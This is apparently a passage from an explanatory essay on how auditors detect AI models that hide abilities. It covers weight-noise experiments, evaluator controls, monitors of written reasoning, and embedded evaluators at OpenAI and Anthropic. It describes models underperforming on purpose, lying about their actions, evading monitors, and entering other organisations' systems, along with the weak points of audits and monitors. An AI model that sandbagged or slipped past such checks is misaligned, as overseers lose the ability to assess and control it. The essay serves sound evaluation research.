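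### Adding noise to a model's weights

Tice and colleagues (2025) tried a method that requires no demonstrations. They added random noise to models' weights and tested them again. Noise normally makes a model worse, but some models that had been underperforming on purpose got better. A little noise probably disrupts whatever makes the model hold back without destroying the ability itself.

The improvement was significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark in which the researchers instructed the model to underperform. It also appeared in two models that they had fine-tuned to do badly without a password. When these models had the password, noise didn't noticeably improve their scores, which supports the explanation.

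The evidence is thinner for models that underperform without being told to. The researchers told one model, Mistral Large, to do its best, but left a developer's note that gave it a reason not to. Its best accuracy with noise was about 1.5 times its accuracy without it. In two runs, noise raised the score from about 20 correct answers out of 30 to all 30. Picking the best of several noisy versions exaggerates the typical gain, and 30 school maths problems are a small sample.

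Tice and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on harder benchmarks, where noise can destroy the ability before the model stops holding back. Suppose a model stops holding back at noise level 5, and it can still do school maths up to level 8 but can carry out a long cyberattack only up to level 3. Its maths score will rise at level 5, but its cyberattack score will stay low. If the most dangerous abilities are the most fragile, noise will often fail to reveal the ones that auditors most want to find. A rise in the score is therefore good evidence of a hidden ability, but a score that doesn't rise is only weak evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

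Mahran proposes a stricter check on the explanation. If noise simply removes the concealment, then at the same noise level a model should give the same reply to each question with and without whatever made it hold back. Matching total scores wouldn't be enough, since noise could correct some answers by luck and spoil others.

### Effort spent on the evaluator, and a control group

Auditors usually respond to a doubtful negative result by giving the model more attempts, better tools or more time to reason. Mahran predicts that if a model still conceals an ability after this, more of the same won't make the concealment easier to detect, but improving the evaluator can. Nobody has tested this prediction. Researchers could take a model with a known lock and increase its attempts, tools and reasoning time while keeping the graders the same, then hold those fixed and give the graders better tools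 or more varied questions.

The first half of the prediction is nearly true by definition, because it excludes every case where elicitation unlocks the hidden ability. The experiments with prompts and fine-tuning show that elicitation often does. The second half is more useful because it suggests where auditors should spend money once ordinary elicitation stops producing new results. Even then, an evaluator that sees only the replies would miss a perfect imitation of a weaker model.

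Either experiment needs the control group of honestly weak models that Mahran recommends. Suppose a method flags 18 of 20 models that are hiding an ability, but also flags 17 of 20 honest models with the same low scores. If one audited model in 20 is hiding something, only about 5% of the flagged models will be, so a flag barely changes the probability that a model is hiding an ability.

Other safety tests have lacked such comparisons. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes. The institute found that many of the tests had no control conditions and relied on anecdotes, and it compared them with 1970s studies that claimed to show apes using sign language. Researchers who run the tests reply that extreme examples can still reveal real dangers.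 That is a fair defence of tests meant only to show that a behaviour is possible, but it doesn't justify using them to detect the behaviour, since false positives and false negatives both matter there.

Auditors can also use records that the model doesn't control. Mahran proves that if an auditor compares several sources of information and the model can falsify only one, the model can hide only what all the others fail to show. For example, if a model falsely claims that it never opened a file, a log that it can't edit would show that it did. But if the log records only which files the model opened, the model could still lie about what it did with their contents.

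A model's written reasoning is a less independent source, because the model writes it along with the answer. Mahran cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read both the reasoning and the answer. The monitor missed 2–6% of successful attempts to underperform when the models hadn't been told about it, and 16–36% when they had.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside auditors who can only send prompts to a model can't add noise to its weights, read its activations or check the developer's logs. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outsiders need deeper access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An independent reviewer could also examine a developer's confidential training data and publish only the conclusion, as Apollo proposes for reviews of training runs.

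Companies began to offer such access, called embedded evaluation, in 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. Access clearly helped, since two people found serious faults in three weeks.

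OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

Later agreements are better on this point. In November, OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of embedded evaluations. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions and will list the questions it couldn't assess. It can't publish what employees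 tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Apollo plans to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, and whether models have attempted it in real use. It will also assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. That last question is about the evaluator's detection rate, so an answer would help readers judge the other results.

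Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Anthropic's arrangement has problems too. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

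Independence matters, but so does what an evaluator can do with its access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title. A reviewer who has every file for four months but uses the developer's own tests may miss the same things the developer missed. Better access also doesn't remove a difficulty that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), where he says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the tests.

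If the same few specialist teams assess every leading model, any blind spot they have will affect all the assessments. METR, for example, took part in the OpenAI pilot, joined the November agreements, and tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Specialists who work with several developers do have an advantage because, as Apollo argues, they can build up expertise that no single company would pay for. Developers could reduce the risk of shared blind spots by also giving some access to people with different training, even if they are less experienced at testing AI.

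Other researchers also need to be able to check the findings. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had got into other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. An embedded evaluator can confirm a company's account, but readers then have to trust the evaluator unless it publishes enough for others to repeat at least some of the tests.

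### Testing without a list of dangers

Most of these methods start with an ability that someone has already thought of. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also provides for open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore a model without a fixed list of tasks. Such testing addresses a gap that better access and stronger elicitation leave open. Outsiders may be particularly good at it because they can bring ideas that the developer's staff don't have.

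A requirement for open-ended testing is hard to enforce, because a team could spend an afternoon chatting with a model and report that it found nothing unexpected. An auditor would need to know who took part, what they were good at, how long they spent, which tools they had and what they tried. Splitting the testers into two separate teams would also let the auditor use the overlap between their findings to estimate how much they both missed.

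Auditors could also measure how often an open-ended search finds unusual abilities. One team could train unusual but harmless abilities into copies of a model, such as recognising which of two obscure dialects influenced a translation. Another team would search those copies, along with untouched ones, without knowing what to look for. If the searchers found only three of 20 planted abilities, their report of finding nothing dangerous in a new model would deserve little weight. A higher success rate would be more reassuring, but it could still overstate how well the search works, since the first team can plant only abilities it has thought of.
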